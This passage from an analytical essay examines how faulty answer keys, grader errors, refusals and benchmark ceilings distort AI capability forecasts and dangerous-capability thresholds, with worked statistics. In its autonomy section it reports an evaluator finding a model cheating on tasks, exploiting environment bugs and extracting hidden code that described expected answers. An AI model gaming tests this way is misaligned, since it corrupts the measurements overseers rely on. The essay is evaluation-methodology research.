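Saturation is a much stronger claim, because if 48 percent is close to TroubleshootingBench's ceiling, correct answers must be marked wrong on about half of the questions. Results from the 12 experts who took the test don't settle whether this is true, since their 80th-percentile score was only 36.4 percent. The remaining questions could have faulty answer keys, or they could depend on hands-on experience that models lack. In the second case the suite isn't saturated, and scores could start rising again without warning.

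The same card has a clearer example of a low plateau, although it concerns medical advice. OpenAI believes that leading models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on HealthBench, the set of graded health conversations. After adjustment for length, GPT-5 scored 57.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0. On a newer version for clinicians, they scored 46.2 and 60.5. This gain suggests that the models improved and the older set did not show it, though OpenAI may also have worked harder on the skills that the newer set measures.

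### Refusals

Models often refuse questions about dangerous biology. If a model knows the answer and the evaluator marks the refusal as a failure, the result is a false fail that has nothing to do with the key. GPT-5.4's results on the 60-question set show how much this can matter:

| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5.4's score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 65% | 0.62 |
| Leave them out | about 80% | 1.39 |
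| Count them as passes | 83.8% | 1.64 |

OpenAI published the first and last figures, and the middle one follows from them if every refused question counted as a failure. The threshold is 80 percent, so GPT-5.4 was below it, level with it or above it depending on the rule. The first and last rows differ by one logit, which equals a year's progress in the earlier seven-year example.

None of the three rules is right in general. Counting refusals as passes assumes the model knows everything it refuses to discuss. Leaving them out assumes the refused questions are as hard as the others, but the most hazardous questions may also be the most specialised. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 percent of its test on human pathogens, so the model's corrected score is based on less than a tenth of the questions.

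The rule for scoring refusals can also change which model ranks higher. On World Class Bio, which has 96 questions about very rare expertise, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2 percent on the questions it answered, and an early version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 percent. GPT-5.4 refused about 16 percent of the questions, and the early GPT-5.5 refused about 5 percent. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 scores about 48 percent and the early GPT-5.5 scores at least 50 percent.

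Some refusals are hard to classify. SecureBio gave an early version of GPT-5.5 nine tasks that involved biological design software. The model sometimes declined, offered a safer alternative and then did much of the original task. In one task, every run contained a refusal, yet some runs earned credit. Excluding runs with refusals would leave nothing to score on that task, and counting them all as failures would hide the help the model gave.

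Scoring a complete refusal as zero makes sense for measuring how much help an ordinary user can get from a released model, but not for forecasting capability, because a user may find a way around the refusal and a later model may refuse less. If developers train successive models to refuse more often, raw scores can stay flat or fall while the models' knowledge grows. Evaluators can reduce the problem by testing versions with fewer safeguards. For example, OpenAI gave SecureBio what it calls a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and switched off its filters for biological risks during the tests.

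### Rubrics and small panels

World Class Bio requires written answers, which SecureBio grades against a list of points an answer must contain and points it must not. A longer answer is more likely to include the required points, but also a forbidden one. A good answer can fail because it takes an equally valid approach that the rubric's author didn't think of.

Some test makers try to reduce grading errors by simplifying each decision. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a set of 149 tasks about modifying laboratory protocols, uses a language model to judge one criterion at a time. In testing, the scores from two graders did not differ significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but language models share many mistakes, and neither grader can correct a wrong criterion.

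Anthropic's tests have shifted from questions with an answer key toward expert judgement. Anthropic reported earlier that Claude went from below the expert baseline on VCT to comfortably above it within a year. In 2026, the company had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In the *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agree with Anthropic that it probably could not, but object that the decision relied heavily on subjective assessments from what may have been fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

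Such assessments have no answer key that could be wrong, and a specialist can recognise a good answer that no rubric anticipated. But with three assessors, one who is unusually strict or lenient can change the overall result. Outsiders also can't regrade the answers unless the developer shares them. OpenAI, too, has little evidence on chemistry. It prioritises biology tests and uses their results for both fields.

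### A threshold at 90 percent and three wrong keys

Suppose a suite has 50 items and a threshold of 90 percent, or 45 passes. If three items have wrong keys, so that correct work on them always fails, the ceiling is 94 percent. A model then has to solve 45 of the 47 sound items, or 95.7 percent, to reach the threshold. The logit of its true solve rate must be 3.11 instead of 2.20, so if models improve by one logit a year, they reach the threshold 11 months later.

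A forecaster would probably miss most of this delay. If the true logit starts at 0 and rises by 1 each year, as before, the published scores for years 0, 1 and 2 are 47.0, 68.7 and 82.8 percent. A straight line through their naive logits reaches 90 percent at year 2.7. The model's underlying pass rate reaches 90 percent at year 2.2, half a year earlier, but the published score doesn't until year 3.1. By the time the score triggers the safeguards, the model has been above the intended level for most of a year.

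Chance makes the crossing less certain. The next table shows how likely a model is to get at least 45 passes in a single run, if it has the same chance on every sound item:

| Underlying pass rate | All 50 keys right | Three keys wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 14% |
| 95% | 96% | 58% |
| 98% | over 99% | 93% |

With six wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score 88 percent, which is below the threshold. A developer might then interpret years of scores in the high eighties as evidence that its models were still safe.

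False passes matter much less than false failures when the threshold is high. If three items passed every response instead of failing every one, a model would need 42 passes on the other 47 items, or 89.4 percent, and would cross the threshold less than a month early. Reviewers of such suites should therefore look first for items that reject correct work.

One test measures how often a model's DNA designs beat those of a free program, as judged by other software. OpenAI has set a threshold of 90 percent for it. GPT-5.6 Sol won 13.7 percent of the time, so the score ceiling doesn't matter yet. Finding out how often the scoring software misjudges a better design would be easier now than after scores reach the eighties.

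### False alarms and missed rises at the low end

With a threshold of 10 percent, or five passes out of 50, the relative effects of the two kinds of error reverse. Three items that accept any response cause a model to cross the threshold 11 months early, because it then needs only two real successes, while three items that reject correct work delay the crossing by less than a month.

Grading errors can cause a false alarm for a model with no relevant ability. If a grader passes 5 percent of wrong work at random, such a model has about a 10 percent chance of getting the five or more passes that trigger an alarm. A developer that tests five such models has a 42 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

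The same false passes also make early gains hard to detect. Here, a tenfold rise in the underlying pass rate, from 0.4 to 4 percent, would raise the expected number of passes only from 2.7 to 4.4, and the count from a single run varies by about two in either direction. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would delay the warning further.

One of OpenAI's tests shows how much the response format can affect low scores. The model must identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one does. With four attempts per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent, against a threshold of 30 percent. If one correct attempt is enough to pass and the attempts are independent, a model that always named one protein at random would pass 59 percent of the problems. The low scores suggest that models usually name several proteins or none, or that passing requires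 more than the card describes. If the first explanation is right, a model could cross the threshold just by learning to name a single protein.

### Cyber

Cyber tests often have a simpler grader. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text called the flag. A model is very unlikely to guess the flag, so false passes are rare. False fails can occur if the system doesn't start or the vulnerability can't be exploited as intended.

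OpenAI's older challenges are mostly saturated, so it selected 63 public challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had seldom solved, even with a lot of computing power. Like the selection process for Humanity's Last Exam, this favours broken challenges. OpenAI required each challenge to have a working environment, which should have removed many of the broken ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 96.7 percent, or about 61 of the 63 challenges. Unless the model had memorized flags from published solutions, at most about two are impossible. A near-perfect score is better evidence that items are solvable than any review before testing, but by then the suite is no longer useful for measuring further progress.

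Choosing items this way also leads forecasters to overestimate progress if they compare GPT-5.3-Codex's original results with a later model's score. GPT-5.3-Codex failed some of the selected challenges through bad luck and would probably do better on them in a new run.

Sometimes evaluators can't run part of a suite. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting weaknesses in web applications, because it had trouble moving the others to its own systems. Leaving them out is better than counting them as failures, but the score then covers only the tasks that were run. If a model passed 30 of the 34, it would score 88 percent, while its score on all 40 could be from 75 to 90 percent. A developer with an 80 percent threshold couldn't tell whether the model had crossed it on the full set.

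### Autonomy and the scoring of cheating

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It labels each task with the time a person would need for it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

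| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Scoring an attempt in which the model cheated poses a problem similar to scoring a refusal. Marking the attempt as a failure is a false fail if the model could have done the task without cheating, and marking it as a success is a false pass if it could not. Excluding the attempt avoids both errors, but it left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

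The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, which would be a year and a half of progress if the horizon doubled every four months. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and its tasks can't give reliable estimates anywhere near 270 hours.

Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's 50 percent time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the organisation fits a logistic curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so an unexpected failure there strongly affects the fit. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9 percent success reduces the log-likelihood, the measure of fit, by 6.9, compared with 0.7 where it predicts 50 percent. Such failures flatten the curve and stretch it toward longer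 tasks, so it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length.

When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, although its record was now strictly better. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. METR attributes the original failures to the models, not to faulty tasks. But a false fail on a broken short task would affect the fit in the same way and could make a model seem more capable of long tasks, while a false fail on a broken long task would make it seem less capable of them.

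One of METR's alternative fits multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995 to allow for occasional failures on the easiest tasks. This caps predicted success at 99.5%, the same kind of ceiling used in the algebra above. METR based the value loosely on research on human error, so it isn't an estimate of how many tasks are faulty.

METR's task suite is too small for a few bad tasks to average out. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. An author of the original study, commenting on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, writes that the team made about as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars. When METR removed the public tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over seven. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks where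 the model had done especially well. METR found no sign that these scores were illegitimate, but a few faulty tasks of similar length could shift the estimate just as much.

Errors in task lengths can also make a model's time horizon misleading, even if METR marks every attempt correctly. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest lengths it assigns are probably too high on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction for this lowers the 50 percent horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, though METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent.

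METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models in software and research work, relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable basis for a safety judgement when the main test fails. But a forecaster can't use the judgement as independent evidence that the trend has continued, because METR had already assumed that it probably would.

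## Estimating and correcting for a ceiling

A forecaster who suspects a ceiling can clean the benchmark and rescore the models, or adjust the published scores using an estimate of the ceiling or of the grader's error rates. Small errors in that estimate matter a lot near the top of the scale.

### Removing or repairing faulty items

Suppose a benchmark has 198 items, ten of which always mark correct work as wrong, and a model passes 184. The model's published score is 92.9 percent, a logit of 2.58. Excluding the ten faulty items leaves 184 passes out of 188, or 97.9 percent, a logit of 3.83. This correction needs no assumption about the shape of the trend or about how faults relate to difficulty.

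The correction depends on reviewers finding the right items. If they find only eight of the ten faults, the logit is 3.42, which closes about two thirds of the gap. If they find all ten but also delete two sound items that the model failed, the logit is 4.52. Those two wrong deletions, out of 198 decisions, add 0.69 logits, as much as halving the model's failure rate would.

The forecaster also needs the result on each item for every model in the trend. If reviewers delete an item, those results are enough to recompute the scores. If they correct the answer key, the forecaster needs the models' stored answers. If they reword a question, the models must be run again, which may be impossible for a model that its developer has withdrawn. Mixing original scores for old models with cleaned scores for new ones creates a jump in the trend. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the corrections alone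 roughly doubled GPT-5.5's score.

### Setting the ceiling from an audit

Often an audit gives only a fault rate, or the results on single items are private. The forecaster can then choose a ceiling c and replace the ordinary logit with

ln(p / (c − p))

which is the logit of p/c. For a published score of 93 percent on 198 items, the result depends heavily on c:

| Assumed ceiling | Corrected pass rate | Corrected logit | Standard error |
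|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.0% | 2.59 | 0.28 |
| 97% | 95.9% | 3.15 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 97.9% | 3.84 | 0.93 |
| 94% | 98.9% | 4.53 | 1.83 |

The first and last logits differ by 1.94, or almost two years of progress at one logit a year. The standard error grows because the correction stretches the small distance between the score and the ceiling, which also magnifies chance variation in the score.

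These standard errors assume that the 198 items were drawn from a larger pool with a known share of faulty items, so the number of faulty items in the set is uncertain. A list of the faulty items is much more useful than a percentage because it removes this uncertainty. If an audit has identified exactly which ten items are faulty, the standard error at a ceiling of 95 percent falls from 0.93 to about 0.51.

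The table also omits uncertainty about c. If an auditor checks 100 random items and finds five faulty ones, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fault rate is about 1.6 to 11.3 percent. The ceiling could be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent, and in the lower part of that range the formula gives no valid result because the score is above the ceiling. Estimating a 5 percent fault rate to within one percentage point takes a random sample of about 1,800 items, more than many benchmarks contain.

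Subtracting the fault rate from 100 usually sets the ceiling too low, as on GSM8K, where models already scored above the result. An impossible result like that at least reveals the mistake. A ceiling that is only slightly too low is more dangerous, because the formula still returns plausible numbers for a while. In the seven-year example, the true ceiling is 95 percent and the true logit rises by exactly 1 each year. The yearly gains that a forecaster would calculate are as follows:

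| Year | Published score | Ceiling set at 100% | At 97% | At 95% | At 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.5% | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 93.3% | 0.38 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1.00 | no value |
| 6 | 94.8% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 1.00 | no value |

If the assumed ceiling is one point too low, steady progress looks like an acceleration of more than 60 percent by year 4. The next score exceeds the assumed ceiling and reveals the error, but the forecaster may already have raised an alarm.

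On GPQA Diamond, the ordinary logit of Vals AI's record scores rose about twice as fast between November 2025 and February 2026 as in the four months before. If all six answer keys that Land and Bikel flagged are wrong and the ceiling is 97 percent, the ceiling-corrected logit rose three times as fast.

Akhtar and colleagues' saturation study uses the highest score so far as the ceiling. That doesn't solve the problem, because the logit formula would then make the best model's ability infinite.

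### Correcting for known grader error

When the fault lies in the grader, there are two error rates to correct for. Solving p = a + (1 − a − b)q for the underlying pass rate gives

q = (p − a) / (1 − a − b)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978) and calls it the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. The corresponding logit is ln((p − a) / (1 − b − p)), which reduces to the audit formula when a is zero.

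The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the grader have marked. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both rates, and propose choosing the calibration answers adaptively to narrow the interval.

One judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey had rates of a = 33.6 and b = 16.2 percent. A score of 80 percent from this judge corrects to 92.4 percent. A score of 85 percent is above the judge's ceiling of 83.8 percent, so it corrects to an impossible 102.4 percent. Either chance raised the score or the error rates don't apply to the model being scored.

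The denominator, 1 − a − b, is about 0.50 for this judge, so every point of error in the score becomes two points in the corrected pass rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. When it is zero, the judge is no better than chance, and its marks contain no information about q. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also requires the judge to be better than chance, and proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood method as an alternative to this correction.

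For strong models, the false-fail rate b needs more careful measurement than the false-pass rate a. An error in b is multiplied by q/(1 − a − b) in the estimate of q, and an error in a by only (1 − q)/(1 − a − b). Suppose people mark 200 answers from a model that is right 95 percent of the time, and the grader passes 20 percent of the wrong answers and fails 5 percent of the right ones. The estimate of a uses only ten answers and has a standard error of about 13 points, but this adds less than one point of uncertainty to q. The estimate of b uses 190 answers and has a standard error of 1.6 points, which adds two points of uncertainty to q. Together they make the logit of q uncertain by nearly half a unit, before any sampling error in the score.

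Measuring the grader's error rates once and reusing them for every model would save a lot of human marking, but it is valid only if those rates are the same on every model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls this judge invariance. The Omni-MATH experiment suggests that this assumption can fail badly. Correcting Gemini 3 Pro's score with Omni-Judge's estimated error rates on GPT-5's answers would raise it only from 83.4 to about 84 percent, while the better judge gave it 89.9. A shared correction can't fix the ranking either, because it applies the same increasing linear function to every score.

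An alternative called PPI++ avoids the assumption by using human marks for each model separately. It takes the pass rate that people gave a small sample of the model's answers and adds λ times the difference between the grader's pass rate on the whole benchmark and its pass rate on the sample. If people pass 94 percent of the sample, and the grader passes 90 percent of the sample and 91 percent of the benchmark, the estimate with λ = 1 is 95 percent. In practice, λ is the value that minimizes the estimate's variance. The method avoids the instability that comes from dividing by a small number, but a forecaster needs new human marks for every model in the trend.

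Neither formula corrects for errors in the answer key unless the people who mark the calibration set work out the answers themselves. If they mark against the stored key, they will repeat its errors.

### Fitting the ceiling along with the trend

A forecaster with no audit can estimate the ceiling from the scores, by fitting a curve with four unknowns:

p = floor + (ceiling − floor) × S(pace × (time − midpoint))

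This is the form of Land and Bikel's model for single items, with time in place of ability. Test theorists have used the form since Barton and Lord's work in 1981. According to *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024), its upper limit allows for slips and inattention by people who know the answer. On a benchmark, the limit must also allow for faults in the items.

Perception researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly. Their curves have an upper limit of 1 minus the observer's lapse rate. Many researchers fixed that rate at zero, and Wichmann and Hill (2001) studied the effects of doing so.

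If the top of the curve is fixed at 100 percent, a single lapse can badly distort the fit. In one example, an observer completed six blocks of about 50 trials and got everything right at the strongest signal, giving a fitted slope of 1.045. One missed trial at that signal, perhaps because the observer blinked, cut the slope to 0.560. The fit could accommodate the error only by flattening the whole curve, as METR's fit does after a failure on a very short task. When Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate vary, the fit gave a lapse rate of 1.4 percent and a slope of 1.062.

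They then ran simulations with seven arrangements of signals, lapse rates from 0 to 5 percent, and between 120 and 960 trials. Fits that wrongly fixed the lapse rate at zero underestimated the slope by up to 30 percent. More trials narrowed the confidence interval without reducing this bias, so with 960 trials the interval often excluded the true slope.

Fixing the lapse rate at a small positive value, such as 2 percent, worked only if the true rate was within about one point of that value. Assuming a 98 percent ceiling for every benchmark would probably work less well, because audited fault rates vary by far more than one point.

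Wichmann and Hill recommended letting the lapse rate vary between 0 and 6 percent. In their simulations, this removed nearly all the bias with at least 480 trials. Prins could not reproduce this result, and he found the most bias when an adaptive procedure chose the signals during the experiment. Benchmark data have a similar weakness because evaluators tend to stop running a benchmark once it saturates, which leaves few scores in the range where a ceiling would show.

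Even in Wichmann and Hill's successful fits, the estimate of the lapse rate was poor. This didn't trouble them, because they wanted only the slope and threshold, but it is a bigger problem for a forecaster who wants to know how far scores can still rise.

*Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a page from the makers of Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting these curves, shows that the data may barely constrain the lapse rate. It simulates 3,000 trials from an observer who never lapses, with success rates between 62 and 85 percent. The best fit has a lapse rate of 6.6 percent, but curves with rates of 0 and 10 percent fit almost as well. Those two curves are nearly identical within the range of the data and diverge above it, where a forecaster would need them.

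### Forecasts that fit a ceiling

Some AI forecasts estimate the upper limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve to predict how the pass rate will rise as a model receives more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. The curve's three main parameters are the pass rate it approaches, the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and its steepness. The paper found this curve more stable than a power law. The curve's upper limit reflects both the limits of the training method and any correct answers the grader rejects, so it is useful for predicting a training run but doesn't measure the benchmark's faults separately.

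*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts the scores of larger models from smaller ones. It tests the small models with different levels of hints and fits one curve to model size and hint level, with an upper limit that can be below 100 percent. Hints let weak models reach the upper part of the curve, which provides some of the data that ordinary score series lack. However, hints that point toward the answer in the key would also help models match the key where it is wrong, and the fitted limit would then be higher than the score a model could get by answering every question correctly without hints.

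An extra parameter in a forecast doesn't always set a ceiling on accuracy. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) multiplies its S-curve by a number between 0.8 and 1. Because the curve describes the error rate, this number caps the error rate of weak models, and a strong model's accuracy can still approach 100 percent.

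Fitting curves to record scores over time has had mixed results. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted straight lines, and logistic and Gompertz curves with free upper limits, to the best scores on five benchmarks up to December 2025. It chose between them using AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better).

| Benchmark | Record scores | Chosen curve | Fitted upper limit |
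|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | logistic | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | logistic | 92% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | Gompertz | 104% |
| GSM8K | 10 | straight line | none |
| MATH | 9 | straight line | none |

The limit for HumanEval is impossible, and the one for GPQA Diamond was soon wrong, since the record has now reached 96.3 percent.

The MMLU figure looks more plausible, because the expert audit's fault rate of about 6.5 percent also suggests a limit near 94. But models gave the stored answer to many of the faulty questions, so the true ceiling is probably higher. The evidence for a limit is also weak, because for the seven scores the logistic curve, which has a limit, scores only slightly better on AIC than a straight line (25.9 versus 27.0).

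The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. For the same maximum pace, a Gompertz curve approaches its limit more slowly than a logistic one, so it can fit the same slowdown with a higher ceiling. The quality of the fit rarely shows which curve is right. *EdgeBench* (2026) compared several S-curves for agents that learn while they work and found that the curves fitted almost equally well, so it chose one based on a theory of how the agents make progress.

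*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) sensibly accepts its own fitted limits only if the curve has already flattened, and would report a limit from a still-rising curve as a lower bound. GPQA Diamond's record was still climbing in November 2025, so under this rule the 92 percent would have been a lower bound. Even when the curve is flat, the limit can be imprecise. On the noisiest of the paper's benchmarks, two reasonable formulas gave limits 5.5 points apart.

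### Leaving out scores near the extremes

Another option is to fit the trend only to scores in the middle of the range, where a ceiling has little effect. This doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling, but the cut-off has to be lower than most people would expect. With a false-fail rate of 5 percent, the naive slope falls below 80 percent of the true slope once the published score passes 79 percent. This happens at a score of 64 percent if the false-fail rate is 10 percent, and at 91 percent if the rate is 2 percent.

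In the seven-year example, a cut-off of 80 percent would leave only the scores from years 0 and 1. The method discards the newest and strongest models, so it can't detect whether progress has recently changed pace. A forecast from the remaining scores assumes that the pace hasn't changed.

Selecting models by score also introduces bias. Suppose a model's expected score on 198 items is 90 percent, and the forecaster drops anything above 90. About half of such models stay in the data because they scored low by chance, and those average about 88.3 percent. The logit of that average is 2.02, compared with 2.20 for 90 percent, so the trend bends down near the cut-off even without a ceiling. A minimum score has the opposite effect, because it keeps the weak models that scored high by chance.

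Forecasters can avoid this bias by selecting on something other than the score, such as release date or results on a different benchmark. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* does something similar at the low end, starting most of its fits after about 1,500 GPU-hours of training, whatever the score is by then.

Wichmann and Hill considered avoiding strong signals for the same reason but advised against it, because researchers don't know the curve in advance and high success rates carry a lot of information about its slope. In one of their arrangements, no signal had a success rate above 80 percent, and lapses still biased the estimated threshold.

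### A curve that stops at 100 percent

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, is an influential case because the Epoch Capabilities Index uses its method. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and models each score as

score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

This curve always rises to 100 percent, but the paper acknowledges that faults in a benchmark can impose a lower ceiling, both in its footnote on benchmark errors and among its limitations. It suggests that users choose benchmarks carefully or give more weight to those they trust. Epoch AI's summary for general readers says that a benchmark saturates at "or close to" 100 percent.

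The paper's alternative to the S-curve is a straight line that stops abruptly. In cross-validation, which tests a fit on data held back from it, the straight line explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores and the S-curve 86.4 percent, while AIC slightly favoured the S-curve. Both versions set the limit at 100, so the comparison gives evidence about how scores approach the limit but not about whether 100 is the right limit.

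Fitting a separate ceiling for each benchmark would add 38 parameters to the model's 253, and the data could not determine the ceilings for benchmarks where the best score is still low. A compromise would be to set ceilings only for benchmarks with a good audit and check how much the index changes.

Combining benchmarks gives some protection against a ceiling, because harder benchmarks can still raise a model's estimated capability after an easier one has levelled off. The combined estimate explained 85 percent of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with 75 percent for the logit of the GPQA Diamond score. The ceiling on GPQA Diamond is only one possible reason for the difference.

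The paper's test for accelerations has a smaller margin for error. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. On real data, it found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below the threshold of 2 for detection, so different assumptions about ceilings might change whether the test detects an acceleration.

### Telling a ceiling from a slowdown

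Published scores can't distinguish a ceiling from a real slowdown, because any series of scores fits any ceiling above its highest score. Dividing each score by the assumed ceiling gives underlying pass rates that reproduce the data exactly. In the seven-year example, steady progress under a 95 percent ceiling produces the same seven scores as progress that slows every year under a 100 percent ceiling. A forecaster who picks the 95 percent ceiling because it straightens the trend has assumed steady progress, so the straight trend isn't evidence of it.

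Whether ability grows steadily depends on the scale used to measure it. *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) explains that changing a test model's ability scale and its curve together can leave the predicted answers the same. A forecaster who insists on a logistic curve rules out these alternatives by assumption.

That assumption still doesn't help much until scores are close to the ceiling. A straight line fitted to the naive logits of years 0 to 3, with no ceiling, misses each of the four scores by less than two points, which is within one standard error for 198 items. But the same line forecasts 99.1 percent for year 6, when the published score is 94.8 percent.

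Evidence from outside the score series can break the tie. Perception researchers add trials with a signal so strong that any error must be a lapse ("free trials" in the Palamedes Toolbox). The closest equivalent for a benchmark is to give the grader answers known to be correct. Specialists would have to write them without seeing the key or the tests, because a benchmark's own reference solution will pass tests built around it. If the grader accepts 60 such answers without a rejection, the false-fail rate is probably below 5 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 answers, again without a rejection. For the hardest items, there may be nobody who can write the answers.

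Reviewing only the newest model's failures takes less work than reviewing every item, since a model that scores 93 percent on 198 items has only 14 failures. The naive logit slope is the true slope multiplied by the share of failures that are real errors, so if specialists find that four of the 14 are real, current progress is about 3.5 times as fast as the naive slope implies. This correction doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling. The result is rough because there are so few failures, and changing one verdict would move the factor to 2.8 or 4.7. The specialists should also review some items that the model passed, without being told which ones it failed, so that they aren't biased toward excusing its failures.

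Continued gains on other benchmarks that test similar skills make a general slowdown less likely, but they can't rule out a group of sound items that are still too hard.

Palamedes Toolbox also suggests estimating one lapse rate across several conditions. For a benchmark, this would mean estimating one ceiling for all models. That is reasonable when the ceiling comes from wrong answer keys that no correct answer can match. It is riskier when the ceiling comes from strict graders or ambiguous questions, because it can then change as models improve. In that case, an audit of last year's failures may give the wrong correction for this year's models.
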